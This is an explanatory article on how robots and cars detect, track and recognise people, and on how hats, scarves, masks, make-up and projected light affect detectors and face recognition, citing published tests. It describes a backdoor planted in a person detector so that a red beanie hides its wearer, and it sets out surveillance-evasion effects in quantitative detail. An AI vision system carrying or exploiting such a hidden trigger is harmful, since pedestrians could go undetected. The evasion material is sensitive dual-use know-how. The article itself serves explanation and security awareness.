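# How robots recognise people, and why a change in appearance can defeat them

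## What does it mean for a robot to recognise a person?

Robots that move among people use software to pick them out in data from cameras and other sensors. The software is trained on a large set of example images, from which it learns patterns such as the outline of a head and shoulders, the layout of a face and the proportions of a body. It then matches new data against these patterns. Delivery robots, surveillance drones and cars with automatic braking all rely on some form of this matching. A person who looks unlike the examples may match less well, so hats, masks, unusual clothes and disguises matter to engineers and to people who don't want to be found.

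Popular accounts often reduce recognition to the simple claim that a robot cannot see someone who puts on a hat or covers their face. Some of this advice began as humour. In a talk based on his comic handbook, *How to Survive a Robot Uprising*, Wilson offered tips on fooling face recognition and gait recognition (gait is the way a person walks). Gerson (2005) quoted Wilson, who has a doctorate in robotics, as saying that "for every robotic sensor there's a weakness", but also quoted his request that nobody take him too seriously.

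Other versions are based on real experiments. Complex (2018), an online magazine, described a baseball hat that projects infrared light from inside the hat onto the wearer's face, and presented it as a win for humans over "robot overlords". According to the article, the hat made FaceNet, a face recognition program, mistake wearers for celebrities, including the musician Moby, 70 percent of the time. The experiment didn't involve a robot, and the program detected a face but identified it as the wrong person, which is very different from failing to notice that someone was there.

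A video demonstration from CSIRO (2020), Australia's national science agency, comes closer to the popular claim. A detection program marks two people, but misses one of them entirely whenever that person puts on a red beanie. The researchers were warning about backdoors, which are hidden rules that someone plants in a program. In this case, the rule makes a chosen garment switch detection off. The video therefore gives no reason to expect a red beanie to have the same effect on a detector that has not been tampered with.

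By contrast, Murphy argued in *The Robots of Gotham* (2018), a roboticist's review of a novel full of surveillance drones, that disguises do not help. She wrote that a grey hood may fool a human observer, but computer vision often relies on gait and distinctive clothing, and the novel's hero gives himself away by his shoes. This was her expert opinion, and she reported no test of it. It need not conflict with the experiments above, because she was writing about tracking a particular individual, while the infrared hat targeted face identification and the beanie targeted the detection of people.

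In 2010, the artist Adam Harvey used make-up and hairstyles to stop a program from finding faces. Many articles then described the project as a defence against being identified, a confusion he has complained about for years. In *CV Dazzle*, he calls the programs for finding and identifying faces "completely different algorithms", each with its own weaknesses, and advises readers to dismiss any article that does not name the algorithm in question. The same caution applies to robots, which may run one such program or several at once.

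### One corridor, five tasks

Suppose a delivery robot meets a woman in the corridor of an apartment building. She is wearing a woollen hat and a scarf over her mouth and nose. "Recognising" her could mean any of five things.

The most basic kind of recognition is sensing that something is in the way, which requires only distance measurements. *LV-DOT* (Xu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for indoor robots that groups nearby distance measurements into clusters and draws a box around each one. At that stage, a box could hold a woman, a trolley or a pillar. Her hat and scarf would only make the box slightly larger.

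Person detection means deciding whether a human is present in the sensor data, and where. A program called a detector marks people in an image and gives each mark a score. In Xu and colleagues' system, a separate detector labels what it finds in the colour image, using a fixed list of classes. Such a detector can use the whole visible figure, including the shoulders, arms and legs, so it can find people who have their backs to the camera. The woman's hat and scarf change only part of the figure.

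Face detection means finding where a face is in an image, without identifying whose it is. A scarf matters much more here, because it hides half of the features the program uses to find a face. Many robots don't need face detection, but a robot that turns towards a speaker or reads expressions does.

Face recognition means deciding whose face it is by comparing it with stored faces. The delivery robot might do this to hand a parcel to the right resident. The program converts the face into a list of numbers (typically 512, 1,024 or 2,048 of them, according to Harvey) and computes how similar the list is to each stored one. Recognition programs typically run face detection on the image first, then process each face it returns (*Spoofing 2D Face Detection*, 2016). A scarf that defeats face detection therefore also defeats face recognition. The robot can still detect a person when it can't name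 the woman or find a face at all.

The remaining task is tracking, which means following one person over time. The robot has to link the figure in this image with the figure in the last one so that it can estimate where she is heading. Xu and colleagues do this for obstacles of every kind by comparing the position and size of each box and the spread of the points inside it. A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining a prediction with a new measurement, then estimates the obstacle's position, speed and acceleration. None of these steps uses a face. If the woman steps into a lift and comes out a minute later, her last position is of little use, and the program has to find her again by her appearance or her walk. This is the situation Murphy had in mind. A conspicuous hat would make her easier to follow, but only while she was wearing it.

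Only face detection and face recognition need a face. A robot can avoid the woman, give way to her or keep track of her without seeing her face.

### The sensors

A colour camera records the light that reaches it from each point of the scene. It captures faces, fabrics and patterns in more detail than any other common sensor, but it needs light, and a single image does not directly measure distance.

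A depth camera records a distance for each point in its image. Xu and colleagues put the reliable range of these cameras at about five metres, within a limited field of view.

Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser light. Many units cover a full circle around the robot at long range, but they update slowly and return scattered points with little visual detail. Xu and colleagues note that this can lead to many false detections. A three-dimensional lidar scans the scene at many heights, while a cheaper two-dimensional one measures a single horizontal slice.

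Radar does something similar with radio waves, which pass through smoke and, to some extent, cloth. It is less established on robots than cameras and lidar, but the BBC's *Scientists work on 'superhuman' vision systems for robots* describes a robot with a spinning radar array and a program that builds a three-dimensional view from the signals. The developers want robots to work where eyes and cameras fail.

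A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that warm surfaces give off, so a person usually stands out against a cooler background, even in complete darkness.

### How two robots combine them

*Look Further* (Shiba, Obata and colleagues, 2026) describes a real robot similar to the one in the corridor example. It makes deliveries in the apartment buildings of Toyota Woven City, a test town near Mount Fuji. The robot is 125 centimetres tall and travels at 0.4 metres per second. Four fisheye cameras, which have a very wide view, cover all sides from its upper part. Two two-dimensional lidars sit 30 centimetres above the floor. Six short-range depth cameras are used only to prevent collisions.

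On this robot, a widely used detector called YOLOv7 draws a box around each person in the camera images. The software then works out which lidar points fall inside each box, and a small neural network sorts those points into "person" and "not person". The software takes the median position of the "person" points as the person's location. To train the small network, the developers kept only the points between a person's ankle and knee, which is roughly where a laser 30 centimetres from the floor hits the body.

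The woman's hat and scarf are more than a metre above the laser, so they cannot affect what it measures. But the software looks for a person among the lidar points only inside a box that came from the camera images. If the camera detector misses her, the laser still measures her shins, but the software does not label those measurements as a person's. The depth cameras, which are used to avoid collisions, do not depend on that label. None of these steps uses face detection or face recognition.

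This robot uses person detection to be courteous. When it finds someone within eight metres, it moves to the left side of the corridor well before they meet. In a study with 42 participants, Shiba and colleagues found that people rated this early move as safer and smoother than stopping, slowing down or swerving at close range. Several said they felt more secure when the robot had visibly responded to them.

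A second robot relies on a depth camera to measure people. Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026), in *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions*, tested a wheeled robot in a hallway with 32 volunteers and then, more informally, on a pavement with several walkers. The onboard depth camera measures where each pedestrian is relative to the robot and how fast the two are approaching each other. From these the software computes a time to collision:

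time to collision = distance ÷ closing speed

If the woman is four metres away and the gap is shrinking by two metres per second, the result is two seconds. The shorter the time, the more strongly the robot steers away or brakes. The formula doesn't use heads, faces or clothes, although the software applies it only to pedestrians it has already detected. Jafari and colleagues add that many classical navigation methods don't distinguish walkers from other moving obstacles. A robot using one of these methods only has to sense that something is in the way.

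### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A detector proposes candidates, which are regions of the image that might contain a person, and gives each one a confidence score. The score is higher when the region better matches the pattern the detector has learned. The engineers who set up the robot choose a threshold, and the software discards every candidate that scores below it. The next section explains how the detector computes the score.

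A detector can make two kinds of error. A miss is a failure to mark a person who is present, and the miss rate is the share of people present whom the detector misses. A false alarm, usually called a false positive in research papers, is a mark where there is no person.

An invented example shows how the two are linked. Ten people are standing in a lobby, and the detector scores them 0.97, 0.94, 0.91, 0.88, 0.82, 0.74, 0.63, 0.55, 0.41 and 0.22. It also scores four objects that are not people: a coat on a stand (0.58), a poster of a runner (0.47), a fire extinguisher (0.33) and a potted plant (0.15).

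| | Threshold 0.6 | Threshold 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| People found | 7 | 9 |
| People missed | 3 | 1 |
| Miss rate | 30% | 10% |
| False alarms | 0 | 3 |

With the lower threshold, the robot finds two more people but also gives way to a coat, a poster and a fire extinguisher. No threshold removes both kinds of error here, because the coat scores higher than three of the people.

Suppose the person who scored 0.63 is the woman from the corridor, bareheaded. When she puts on her hat and scarf, her score falls to 0.52. With the threshold at 0.6, she disappears from the output and the miss rate rises to 40 percent. With the threshold at 0.3, nothing changes. The hat and scarf hide her only at the higher threshold, and they would not have hidden her at either if her score had started at 0.94. A report that a garment defeats a detector therefore means little unless it gives the threshold and the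 wearer's score in normal clothes.

Judging a detector on a single image is also harsh, because a robot takes many. Shiba and colleagues observed that their detector sometimes misses a person in one image after finding them in the previous one. Their software therefore keeps a running estimate of the probability that somebody is ahead, and the robot changes lanes when this estimate passes a separate threshold. If the woman walks at 1.2 metres per second towards a robot moving at 0.4, they close a gap of eight metres in five seconds. A camera that takes ten images a second would record her about fifty times in that period, so a few scattered misses would do little harm. A hat that lowered her score in all fifty images could keep the estimate below the threshold.

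Developers can also reduce false alarms by checking one sensor's detections against another's. Where the views of the depth camera and the lidar overlap, Xu and colleagues keep an obstacle from the camera only if the lidar has detected one in the same place. Any such rule risks discarding an obstacle that one sensor misses.

Published accuracy figures often combine the two kinds of error. Shiba and colleagues report an average precision of 95.0 percent for locating people to within 30 centimetres. Average precision summarises performance over many thresholds, and it rises when a detector finds more people and raises fewer false alarms. The figure covers everyone in their validation data, so it doesn't show how well the detector worked on people wearing hats or scarves.

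### Why a car counts

A car with automatic emergency braking has to do what the delivery robot does, though few owners would call it a robot. It must sense its surroundings, determine whether a person is ahead and change its motion as a result. It doesn't need to identify the person, but it does need to distinguish a person from a bin, because a pedestrian at the kerb may step into the road and a bin will stay where it is.

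At 50 kilometres per hour, the car covers eight metres in about 0.6 seconds, while the delivery robot takes 20 seconds. Missing a person in several images in a row would only make the robot impolite, but it can leave the car without enough distance to stop. The researchers behind the red beanie warned in a CSIRO article that a backdoor in a driverless car's software could leave pedestrians undetected. Cars are also useful as evidence because regulators, insurers and researchers have tested their person detection far more thoroughly than that of most indoor robots.

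## How does a vision system pick out a human shape or a face?

A program stores a photograph as a grid of brightness values, usually from 0 for black to 255 for white. A colour photograph is three such grids. No single value shows whether a pixel belongs to a person or to the wall behind, so a detector computes measurements over many pixels and combines them into a confidence score. Until the mid-2010s, engineers usually designed the measurements by hand, and the software learned only how to combine them. Most new systems use neural networks, which also learn the measurements from example images. The hand-built methods have largely fallen out of use, but their arithmetic is simple enough to show how a hat changes a score.

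### Light and dark rectangles

In *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features*, Viola and Jones (2001) described a face detector that processed 15 small images a second on an ordinary computer of the time, about 15 times as fast as an earlier system they ran for comparison.

The detector works on a square window of 24 by 24 pixels, which it moves across the image and enlarges to find bigger faces. Inside the window it computes rectangle features. The simplest kind is the difference in total brightness between two neighbouring rectangles of the same size. Suppose the strip across a person's eyes has an average brightness of 70, and a strip of the same size across the upper cheeks averages 130. If each strip covers 40 pixels, the difference is 40 × (130 − 70) = 2,400. On a blank wall, the same two strips give a difference near zero.

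The program adds up rectangles quickly because it first builds a table that holds, for every pixel, the sum of all the values above it and to its left. The sum over any rectangle then takes four look-ups at its corners, whatever its size:

sum = bottom right − top right − bottom left + top left

More than 180,000 rectangle features fit into the window. To choose among them, Viola and Jones used AdaBoost, a training method that builds one strong test out of many weak ones. Each weak test compares a single feature with a cut-off. In every round, AdaBoost picks the weak test with the lowest error on the training images, then gives more weight to the images that test got wrong, so that errors on them count more in the next round. In the final strong test, a weak test with error rate e has a vote of ln((1 − e) ÷ e). An error rate of 20 percent gives a vote of 1.39, and 45 percent gives 0.20. The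 early picks had error rates of 10 to 30 percent and the late ones 40 to 50 percent, so a typical early pick counts several times as much as a late one.

The first feature selected for detecting faces compares the brightness of the eyes with that of the upper cheeks, and the second compares the eyes with the bridge of the nose. The eyes are usually darker in both comparisons. These contrasts persist through changes of expression and most changes of lighting, but a pale bandage over the eyes or make-up that reverses light and dark disrupts them. Harvey designed his 2010 make-up and hairstyles to defeat this type of detector.

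The detector is fast because it arranges its tests in a cascade, a series of stages, and stops processing a window as soon as the window fails one. Viola and Jones's longer account, *Robust Real-Time Face Detection* (2004), describes a test in which the detector judged 75 million windows in 130 photographs containing 507 faces. The first stage uses only two features, and it rejects about half of the windows without a face while keeping almost every face. The full detector has 38 stages and 6,060 features, but it computes an average of only about eight features per window.

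The stages multiply. If each of ten stages keeps 99 percent of faces and 30 percent of everything else, then

share of faces kept = 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90

share of non-faces kept = 0.30¹⁰ ≈ 0.000006

Even that tiny share of 75 million windows would leave about 440 false alarms. A real face also has to pass every stage, so the detector can easily miss one that is partly hidden. If the face fails at the eyes, later stages never measure the chin or the hairline. Viola and Jones noticed, but did not measure, that their detector usually failed when something covered the eyes and usually still worked when something covered the mouth. It also became unreliable when a head tilted sideways by more than about 15 degrees or turned by more than about 45, because they had trained it on upright faces seen from the front.

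Their results also show the trade-off between misses and false alarms. With a strict threshold, the detector found 76.1 percent of the faces and raised 10 false alarms across the whole test, while a lenient threshold increased those figures to 93.9 percent and 167.

### Edges and outlines

Rectangle features worked much less well on whole bodies. Viola and Jones applied their method to pedestrians in 2003. *Ten Years of Pedestrian Detection, What Have We Learned?* (Omran, Hosang and colleagues, 2014) gives its miss rate as 95 percent on the Caltech benchmark, a large set of street scenes filmed from a moving car in Los Angeles. A likely reason is that a coat can be lighter or darker than the street behind it, so a clothed body has no fixed pattern of light and dark, though its outline is more consistent.

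In *Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection*, Dalal and Triggs (2005) built a detector that relies on outlines. Their method (HOG) describes each window of an image by the directions of the edges in it. It separated people from background almost perfectly on the existing test images, so they assembled a harder set of more than 1,800 annotated pictures of people.

The standard window is 64 pixels wide and 128 high. For each pixel, the program subtracts the brightness of the left neighbour from that of the right, and the brightness of the pixel above from that of the pixel below. If the differences are 120 and 50, the edge has a strength of √(120² + 50²) = 130 and a direction of about 23 degrees. The program sorts directions into nine 20-degree bins, which together cover 180 degrees. A change from light to dark counts the same as one from dark to light, so a black coat against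 a white wall produces the same description as a white coat against a black wall.

The rest is counting:

- The program divides the window into cells of 8 by 8 pixels, which gives 8 × 16 = 128 cells. In each cell it adds up the edge strengths for each of the nine directions.
- It groups the cells into overlapping blocks of 2 by 2. A block holds 4 × 9 = 36 numbers.
- The blocks move one cell at a time, so 7 fit across the window and 15 fit down it, or 105 in all.
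- The complete description has 105 × 36 = 3,780 numbers.

Within each block, the program divides the 36 numbers by their overall size (the square root of the sum of their squares). If a passing cloud halves every brightness difference, the divided numbers stay almost the same. Dalal and Triggs found that doing this in overlapping blocks was important for good results.

The score is a weighted sum. If x is the list of 3,780 numbers, w is a list of 3,780 weights and b is a constant, then

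score = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₃₇₈₀x₃₇₈₀ + b

A training method called a support vector machine sets the weights using example windows with and without people, choosing weights that separate the two groups as widely as possible. The trained detector gives the most weight to edges along the silhouette, especially around the head, shoulders and feet. Edges inside the silhouette are less reliable because clothes vary so much, and long vertical ones tend to lower the score.

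### What a hat does to the numbers

Suppose a person 175 centimetres tall fills 96 pixels of the window's 128-pixel height, leaving 16 pixels above and 16 below. At that scale, a hat brim 40 centimetres across is 22 pixels wide. The table shows the top five of the sixteen rows of cells, with a dot for background.

| Row | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · |
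| 2 | · | · | · | crown | crown | · | · | · |
| 3 | · | · | brim | brim | brim | brim | · | · |
| 4 | · | · | · | face | face | · | · | · |
| 5 | · | · | shoulder | shoulder | shoulder | shoulder | · | · |

The hat changes six of the 128 cells, or about 5 percent. But those six cells belong to 13 blocks, and the program rescales each block as a whole, so all 13 × 36 = 468 numbers in those blocks can change. That is 12 percent of the description, in an area where the weights are large.

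In a toy version with three features, the vertical edge at the side of the head has a weight of 1.5, a horizontal edge beside the head has a weight of −1.0, and the slope of the shoulder has a weight of 2.0, with b = −1.2. The program reports a person when the score is above zero.

bareheaded: 1.5 × 0.4 − 1.0 × 0.0 + 2.0 × 0.5 − 1.2 = 0.40

with the hat: 1.5 × 0.1 − 1.0 × 0.4 + 2.0 × 0.5 − 1.2 = −0.45

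The brim hides part of the head's upright outline and adds a flat edge where people in the training images rarely had one. Here that is enough to turn a detection into a miss. The full sum also includes 3,312 numbers from the rest of the window, which the brim doesn't change. A wearer whose shoulders, legs and feet match the learned outline well can therefore still score above zero even if the head contributes nothing.

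### From chosen measurements to learned ones

For several years, researchers improved on HOG by adding hand-built measurements. In 2008 the deformable part model combined a HOG template of the whole body with smaller templates for its parts, which could shift a little to fit a bent arm or a long stride. Other detectors added colour. Omran and colleagues compared more than 40 methods on the Caltech benchmark and traced most of the progress to better measurements. One detector that combined edge directions with colour had a miss rate of 56.34 percent, compared with 22.49 percent for the best combination of methods in 2014.

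The choice of training images mattered as much as the method. Omran and colleagues trained one of their detectors on INRIA, a set of photographs taken in cities, on beaches and in mountains, and it missed 50.17 percent of pedestrians in the Caltech scenes. The same design trained on Caltech's own street scenes missed 34.81 percent.

In 2014, neural networks did no better than hand-built detectors at finding pedestrians, and Omran and colleagues saw no clear evidence that networks could learn good measurements from pedestrian images alone. They noted that nobody had yet reported results for a network first trained on ImageNet, which contains more than a million labelled photographs of all kinds of things. This preliminary training soon became routine, and results improved quickly. *Pedestrian Detection with Autoregressive Network Phases* (2018) reports a miss rate of 6.45 percent on Caltech.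 *PedHunter* (2019) reports 2.31 percent, but its developers trained it on labels they had corrected by hand, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

These miss rates are averages over a range of thresholds, from those that give one false alarm per hundred images to those that give one per image. They also come from the benchmark's "reasonable" setting, which leaves out people who are very small in the image or mostly hidden, so a miss rate of 2 percent is a poor guide to how often a system would miss someone behind a parked van.

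### How a neural detector works

Most neural detectors are built from convolutions. A convolution slides a small grid of weights over the image, multiplies each weight by the value beneath it and adds up the results. For example, a grid might have three rows, each with the weights −1, 0 and 1. Where a dark coat (brightness 20) meets a pale wall (200), the result is 3 × (200 − 20) = 540. On the plain wall it is zero. This grid measures vertical edges, much as HOG does, but in a neural network no engineer chooses the weights.

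Training sets the network's weights. People draw boxes around the pedestrians in thousands of images. The training program runs the network on an image, compares the boxes the network predicts with the drawn ones, and computes a single number for the size of the error. It then changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats the whole process a very large number of times.

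Each layer of a network applies many such grids and passes the results to the next layer. The layers often shrink the image, so a grid of fixed size covers more of the original scene in each successive layer. If each layer uses 3-by-3 grids and halves the width and height, the results in five successive layers depend on patches 3, 7, 15, 31 and 63 pixels across. The smallest patches can hold an edge or a spot of colour, and the middle-sized ones can hold a shoe, an ear or the curve of a shoulder. The largest is nearly as wide as the HOG window, so at that depth the network can respond to a head above shoulders above legs. This progression from edges to parts to bodies is a simplification, because training keeps whatever helps to separate people from background, including texture and surroundings.

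The final layers output boxes and scores. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, tested two common designs. YOLO ("you only look once") detectors compute all the boxes and scores in one pass over the image, which makes them fast enough for video. Cascade R-CNN first proposes rough regions that might contain something, then scores and adjusts the boxes in several steps.

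For each box, the network usually produces a raw number z and converts it into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A raw value of 2 becomes 0.88, and −1 becomes 0.27. The result looks like a probability but may not be an accurate one. Khoshkdahan and colleagues ran eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians photographed in 31 European cities. When they raised the threshold from 0.25 to 0.75, Cascade R-CNN's miss rate rose from 5.63 to 10.80 percent, and ALFNet's rose from 34.11 to 60.62 percent. A threshold that suits one detector can therefore make another miss most pedestrians.

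### Removing duplicates

A person usually produces several overlapping boxes, because windows or regions a few pixels apart contain almost the same picture. Viola and Jones averaged the corners of overlapping boxes. Most neural detectors use a procedure called non-maximum suppression, which depends on a measure of overlap known as intersection over union:

overlap = area that both boxes share ÷ area that the two boxes cover together

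The program keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set limit, often about 0.5, and repeats this with the boxes that remain. The overlap is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For example, if two boxes are each 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and one is shifted 10 pixels to the right, they share 30 × 100 = 3,000 square pixels and together cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000, so the overlap is 0.6. If they score 0.91 and 0.84, the program keeps only the box that scored 0.91.

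This works well when both boxes belong to one person. But when a couple walk arm in arm and one partly hides the other, their boxes may overlap just as much, and the program deletes a correct detection. The robot would then register one person instead of two, whatever they were wearing. Some newer detectors avoid this problem because they don't need a separate clean-up step. Their training rewards a single box per person and penalises extra ones.

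Researchers use the same measure to score detectors. Khoshkdahan and colleagues counted a pedestrian as found only if the detector's box overlapped the hand-drawn one by at least 0.5. A box around only a person's head and chest would count as a miss in their test, though it might be enough to make a robot stop.

### Attention and text descriptions

Attention, the central operation in a type of network called a transformer, directly connects distant parts of an image, which convolutions can connect only after several layers. The network computes a relevance value for each pair of image patches and turns these values into weights that add up to 1. It then updates each patch with a weighted mixture of information from the others. For example, if three patches have relevance values of 2, 1 and 0, the usual formula raises e to the power of each value and divides each result by the sum of all three,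 which gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With attention, evidence from a pair of shoes can affect how the network processes the shape above them, even if a shopping trolley hides everything in between. YOLOv12, one of the detectors that Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested, builds attention into the fast single-pass design.

Most detectors can report only the classes on a fixed list. COCO, the image collection used to train many YOLO detectors, has 80 classes, including "person". Open-vocabulary detectors such as Grounding DINO and YOLO-World accept a written description instead. They convert the description and each region of the image into lists of numbers, and a region scores higher the more similar its list is to the description's. An operator can ask for "person in a yellow raincoat" without first collecting pictures of raincoats. These detectors still learn to match words to pictures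 from training examples, so an unusual figure may still score poorly as a "person".

### What robots and cars run now

OpenCV, a widely used free library for computer vision, is moving away from the older methods. Mallick (2025) listed the Viola-Jones and HOG detectors among the parts leaving the main library in version 5, with the advice to use deep learning for detection instead. heise online's *OpenCV 5.0 brings LLMs to the Computer Vision Library* reports that the new version runs transformers more efficiently and can run models that combine images and language. OpenCV's *Object Detection (xobjdetect module)* still includes tutorials for the Viola-Jones cascade, and its *HOG (Histogram of Oriented Gradients) descriptor and object detector* still documents ready-made people detectors, so a hobbyist's robot could well be running one of the older methods.

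Modern pedestrian detection relies mainly on convolutional networks and transformers, according to Khoshkdahan and colleagues. The delivery robot in Woven City uses YOLOv7, a convolutional detector released in 2022, four years before the study of the robot appeared. A robot may keep its detector for years after researchers have moved on to newer ones, so tests of older models can still apply to machines in use. Car makers publish less about their software, and outsiders often can't tell which detector a car runs.

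Face detection has changed in the same way. *Analysis of face detection, face landmarking, and face recognition performance* (Golob, 2022) compared an HOG face detector with a convolutional one on four sets of photographs. The HOG detector found an average of 89.0 percent of uncovered faces, and the convolutional one found 98.5 percent. The gap was widest on a set chosen for extreme poses and expressions, where the HOG detector found 71.1 percent and the convolutional one 94.1 percent.

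### From a face to a name

Once a program has found a face, it locates keypoints as the first step in making the image comparable with stored ones. Golob used either 5 points around the eyes and nose or 68 points that also trace the jaw, eyebrows and lips. With the HOG detector and 5 points, the typical error on uncovered faces was 6 percent of the distance between the eyes, or roughly four millimetres on an adult.

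The program then aligns the face by turning, resizing and shifting the image until the keypoints sit in standard positions. Suppose it finds the eyes at pixel coordinates (100, 120) and (140, 150). They are 40 pixels apart horizontally and 30 vertically, so the distance between them is √(40² + 30²) = 50 pixels and the head is tilted by about 37 degrees. If the standard position has level eyes 40 pixels apart, the program rotates the image by 37 degrees and shrinks it to 80 percent. If the keypoints are misplaced, the recognition network receives a crooked or badly cropped face. A mask can cause this error before any comparison begins because it covers some of the keypoints.

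A neural network converts the aligned face into the list of numbers that the program will compare. One common way to train it uses photographs in threes, two of the same person and one of somebody else. Whenever the two matching photographs don't lie closer together than the mismatched ones by a set margin, the training program adjusts the weights. The individual numbers have no simple meaning such as "length of nose". Only the distances between lists matter. For two lists a and b with n numbers each, the distance is

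d(a, b) = √((a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … + (aₙ − bₙ)²)

Some programs compare the angle between the lists instead of the distance. If every list is scaled to a length of 1, both measures give the same ranking, because d² = 2 − 2 cos θ, where d is the distance and θ is the angle.

A hypothetical robot stores only three numbers for each of two residents, (0.2, 0.9, 0.4) for Ana and (0.8, 0.1, 0.6) for Ben. It identifies a person as the nearest resident if the distance is below 0.6. Ana then approaches the robot three times.

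| Ana's appearance | Numbers from the new image | Distance to Ana | Distance to Ben | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare face | (0.3, 0.8, 0.4) | 0.14 | 0.88 | Ana |
| Scarf over nose and mouth | (0.2, 0.3, 0.9) | 0.78 | 0.70 | Nobody |
| Patterned light on the face | (0.7, 0.4, 0.6) | 0.73 | 0.32 | Ben |

With the scarf, her distance to each stored face is above the limit of 0.6, so the robot treats her as a stranger. The light brings her measurements close to Ben's, so the robot mistakes her for him and offers her his parcel. The infrared hat exploited the same kind of error to make the system identify its wearers as celebrities.

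Comparison by distance makes it easy to add people, since the system only has to store a list for each new resident. Golob instead trained his recognition program to sort faces into ten known identities. A program of that kind needs further training before it can recognise an eleventh person. It also assigns a stranger one of its existing identities unless its developers add a way to handle unknown faces.

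The more faces a robot stores, the more likely it is to mistake a stranger for someone it knows. If a stranger has a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching any one resident by accident, and the comparisons are independent, a robot that stores 200 residents will misidentify the stranger about 2 percent of the time. Its engineers can require a smaller distance for a match, but then the robot is more likely to fail to recognise a resident in new glasses.

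## Can a hat or a mask stop a robot from finding or recognising a face?

A hat rarely hides a face from a detector. A scarf or mask that covers the nose hides it much more often, and also makes the wearer harder to identify when the detector does find the face. Researchers measure the effects on detection and identification separately.

### Hats, scarves and sunglasses

Wilber, Shmatikov and Belongie (2016) compared everyday coverings directly in *Can we still avoid automatic face detection?*, which is now ten years old. They ran photographs through Facebook's face detector, using test accounts that Facebook provided for app developers. Some photographs came from ARFace, a laboratory collection of 135 people, and others from UMB-DB, which has 143. The numbers of missed faces in the table are calculated from the percentages.

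| Collection | Covering | Images | Faces found | Faces missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARFace | None | 417 | 99.5% | 2 |
| ARFace | Sunglasses | 417 | 96.4% | 15 |
| ARFace | Scarf, usually below the nose | 417 | 88.0% | 50 |
| UMB-DB | None | 883 | 99.8% | 2 |
| UMB-DB | Hat | 183 | 94.5% | 10 |
| UMB-DB | Hair over the face | 33 | 90.9% | 3 |
| UMB-DB | Scarf, usually over the nose | 151 | 57.0% | 65 |

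Hats had an effect, but the detector still found about 19 out of 20 people who wore one. That figure covers every hat in the collection, so we can't tell from it whether a wide brim pulled down over the eyes has more effect than a cap. Scarves had a much larger effect. Wilber and colleagues suggest that results differed between the two collections because the UMB-DB scarves typically covered the nose and the people wearing them tended to close their eyes. The woman in the apartment corridor, with her scarf over her mouth and nose, resembles the UMB-DB group.

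To find out which parts of a face matter most for detection, the researchers tested the detector on 1,345 everyday photographs in which each keypoint, such as the tip of the nose, is labelled as visible or hidden. Most of the faces have something in front of them, yet the detector found 97.8 percent of all the faces and missed only 30. When the tip of the nose was hidden, it found just 61.9 percent. Hiding the mouth lowered the detection rate more than hiding the eyes did.

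The figure for the nose comes from few examples. At most 79 faces in the collection had a hidden nose tip, and that assumes all 30 missed faces had one (30 ÷ 0.381). Wilber and colleagues also point out that an object in front of the nose usually covers other keypoints, so their result does not prove that the detector needed the nose itself.

The eyes also mattered. In another experiment, the researchers drew bars across the eyes in 100 photographs of celebrities. The detector found about 2 percent of the faces with the thickest white bars and about 21 percent with the thickest black bars. The researchers suggest that white bars hid more faces probably because white paint removes the natural shadows around the eyes. Viola and Jones's detector relied on the same shadows. Sunglasses are dark and cover less of the face than the thickest bars, which may be why they had so little effect.

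All these results come from one company's software in 2016. Facebook did not reveal its confidence scores, so the test could not show how close the scores for people in hats came to falling below the threshold.

### Detectors and masks since 2016

Most face detectors of that period were trained on pictures of uncovered faces. A collection called MAFA, with 30,811 images containing 34,806 covered faces, let developers train and test detectors on covered faces too. *A survey of face recognition techniques under occlusion* (Zeng, Veldhuis and Spreeuwers, 2020) describes several detectors designed for such faces. One, the Face Attention Network, was trained with maps that marked the area of each face, so that it gave more weight to measurements from those areas. It reached an average precision of 88.3 percent on MAFA. The developers of another detector hid the most distinctive part of each training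 face, which forced the network to use the rest.

Zeng and colleagues warn that developers of general face detectors rarely published results on MAFA, so these scores don't show how much the special designs helped. The collection is also flawed because hands or other objects, rather than masks, cover some of its faces, according to *A Comparative Study of Face Detection Algorithms for Masked Face Detection* (Iqbal, Shekar and Mishra, 2023).

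Ordinary detectors did less well with masks. Golob digitally added masks to the four sets of photographs from the previous section. The share of faces that the older HOG detector found fell from 89.0 to 64.7 percent. The convolutional detector's share fell by about a fifth, from 98.5 to 77.8 percent, and on the set with extreme poses and expressions it found only 63.5 percent of the masked faces.

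Iqbal and colleagues ran a harsher test. They blacked out the lower half of every face in the validation images of WIDER FACE, a standard collection that includes many small and partly hidden faces. They then ran seven detectors from 2016 to 2019 on these images without retraining. The best scores were 84 percent on the easy images, 80 percent on the medium ones and 59 percent on the hard ones. Like average precision, these scores reflect false alarms.

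A large network called RetinaFace performed best on the easy and medium images. It predicts boxes for both the torso and the face and uses the position of one to estimate the position of the other, so a visible body can help it find a covered face. On the hard images, a network with fewer than 100,000 adjustable weights did slightly better. Iqbal and colleagues think this may be because RetinaFace also reconstructs the three-dimensional shape of each face, which is difficult when the face is tiny and half of it is black.

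Real masks at close range have caused less trouble. In *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (Ibsen, Ide and colleagues, 2026), RetinaFace and an older neural detector, MTCNN, found every masked face when volunteers stood in a bright room in front of a white wall. Yet MTCNN had come last in Iqbal and colleagues' test. The tests differ in many ways, but face size is probably an important one. If a face is 160 pixels high at one metre, it is only 20 pixels high at eight metres, and a mask leaves about 10 of those uncovered. A robot may therefore find a masked face easily at the door of a flat but miss it at the far end of the corridor.

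The third detector in that room came from dlib, a free software library, and it found 92 percent of the masked faces. Its average confidence score for a real face fell from 0.60 without a mask to 0.17 with one, while RetinaFace's stayed at 0.98. Both programs found most of the masked faces, but a slightly higher threshold could make dlib miss many of them, whereas RetinaFace's threshold could rise much further before it did.

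### Why a mask changes the comparison

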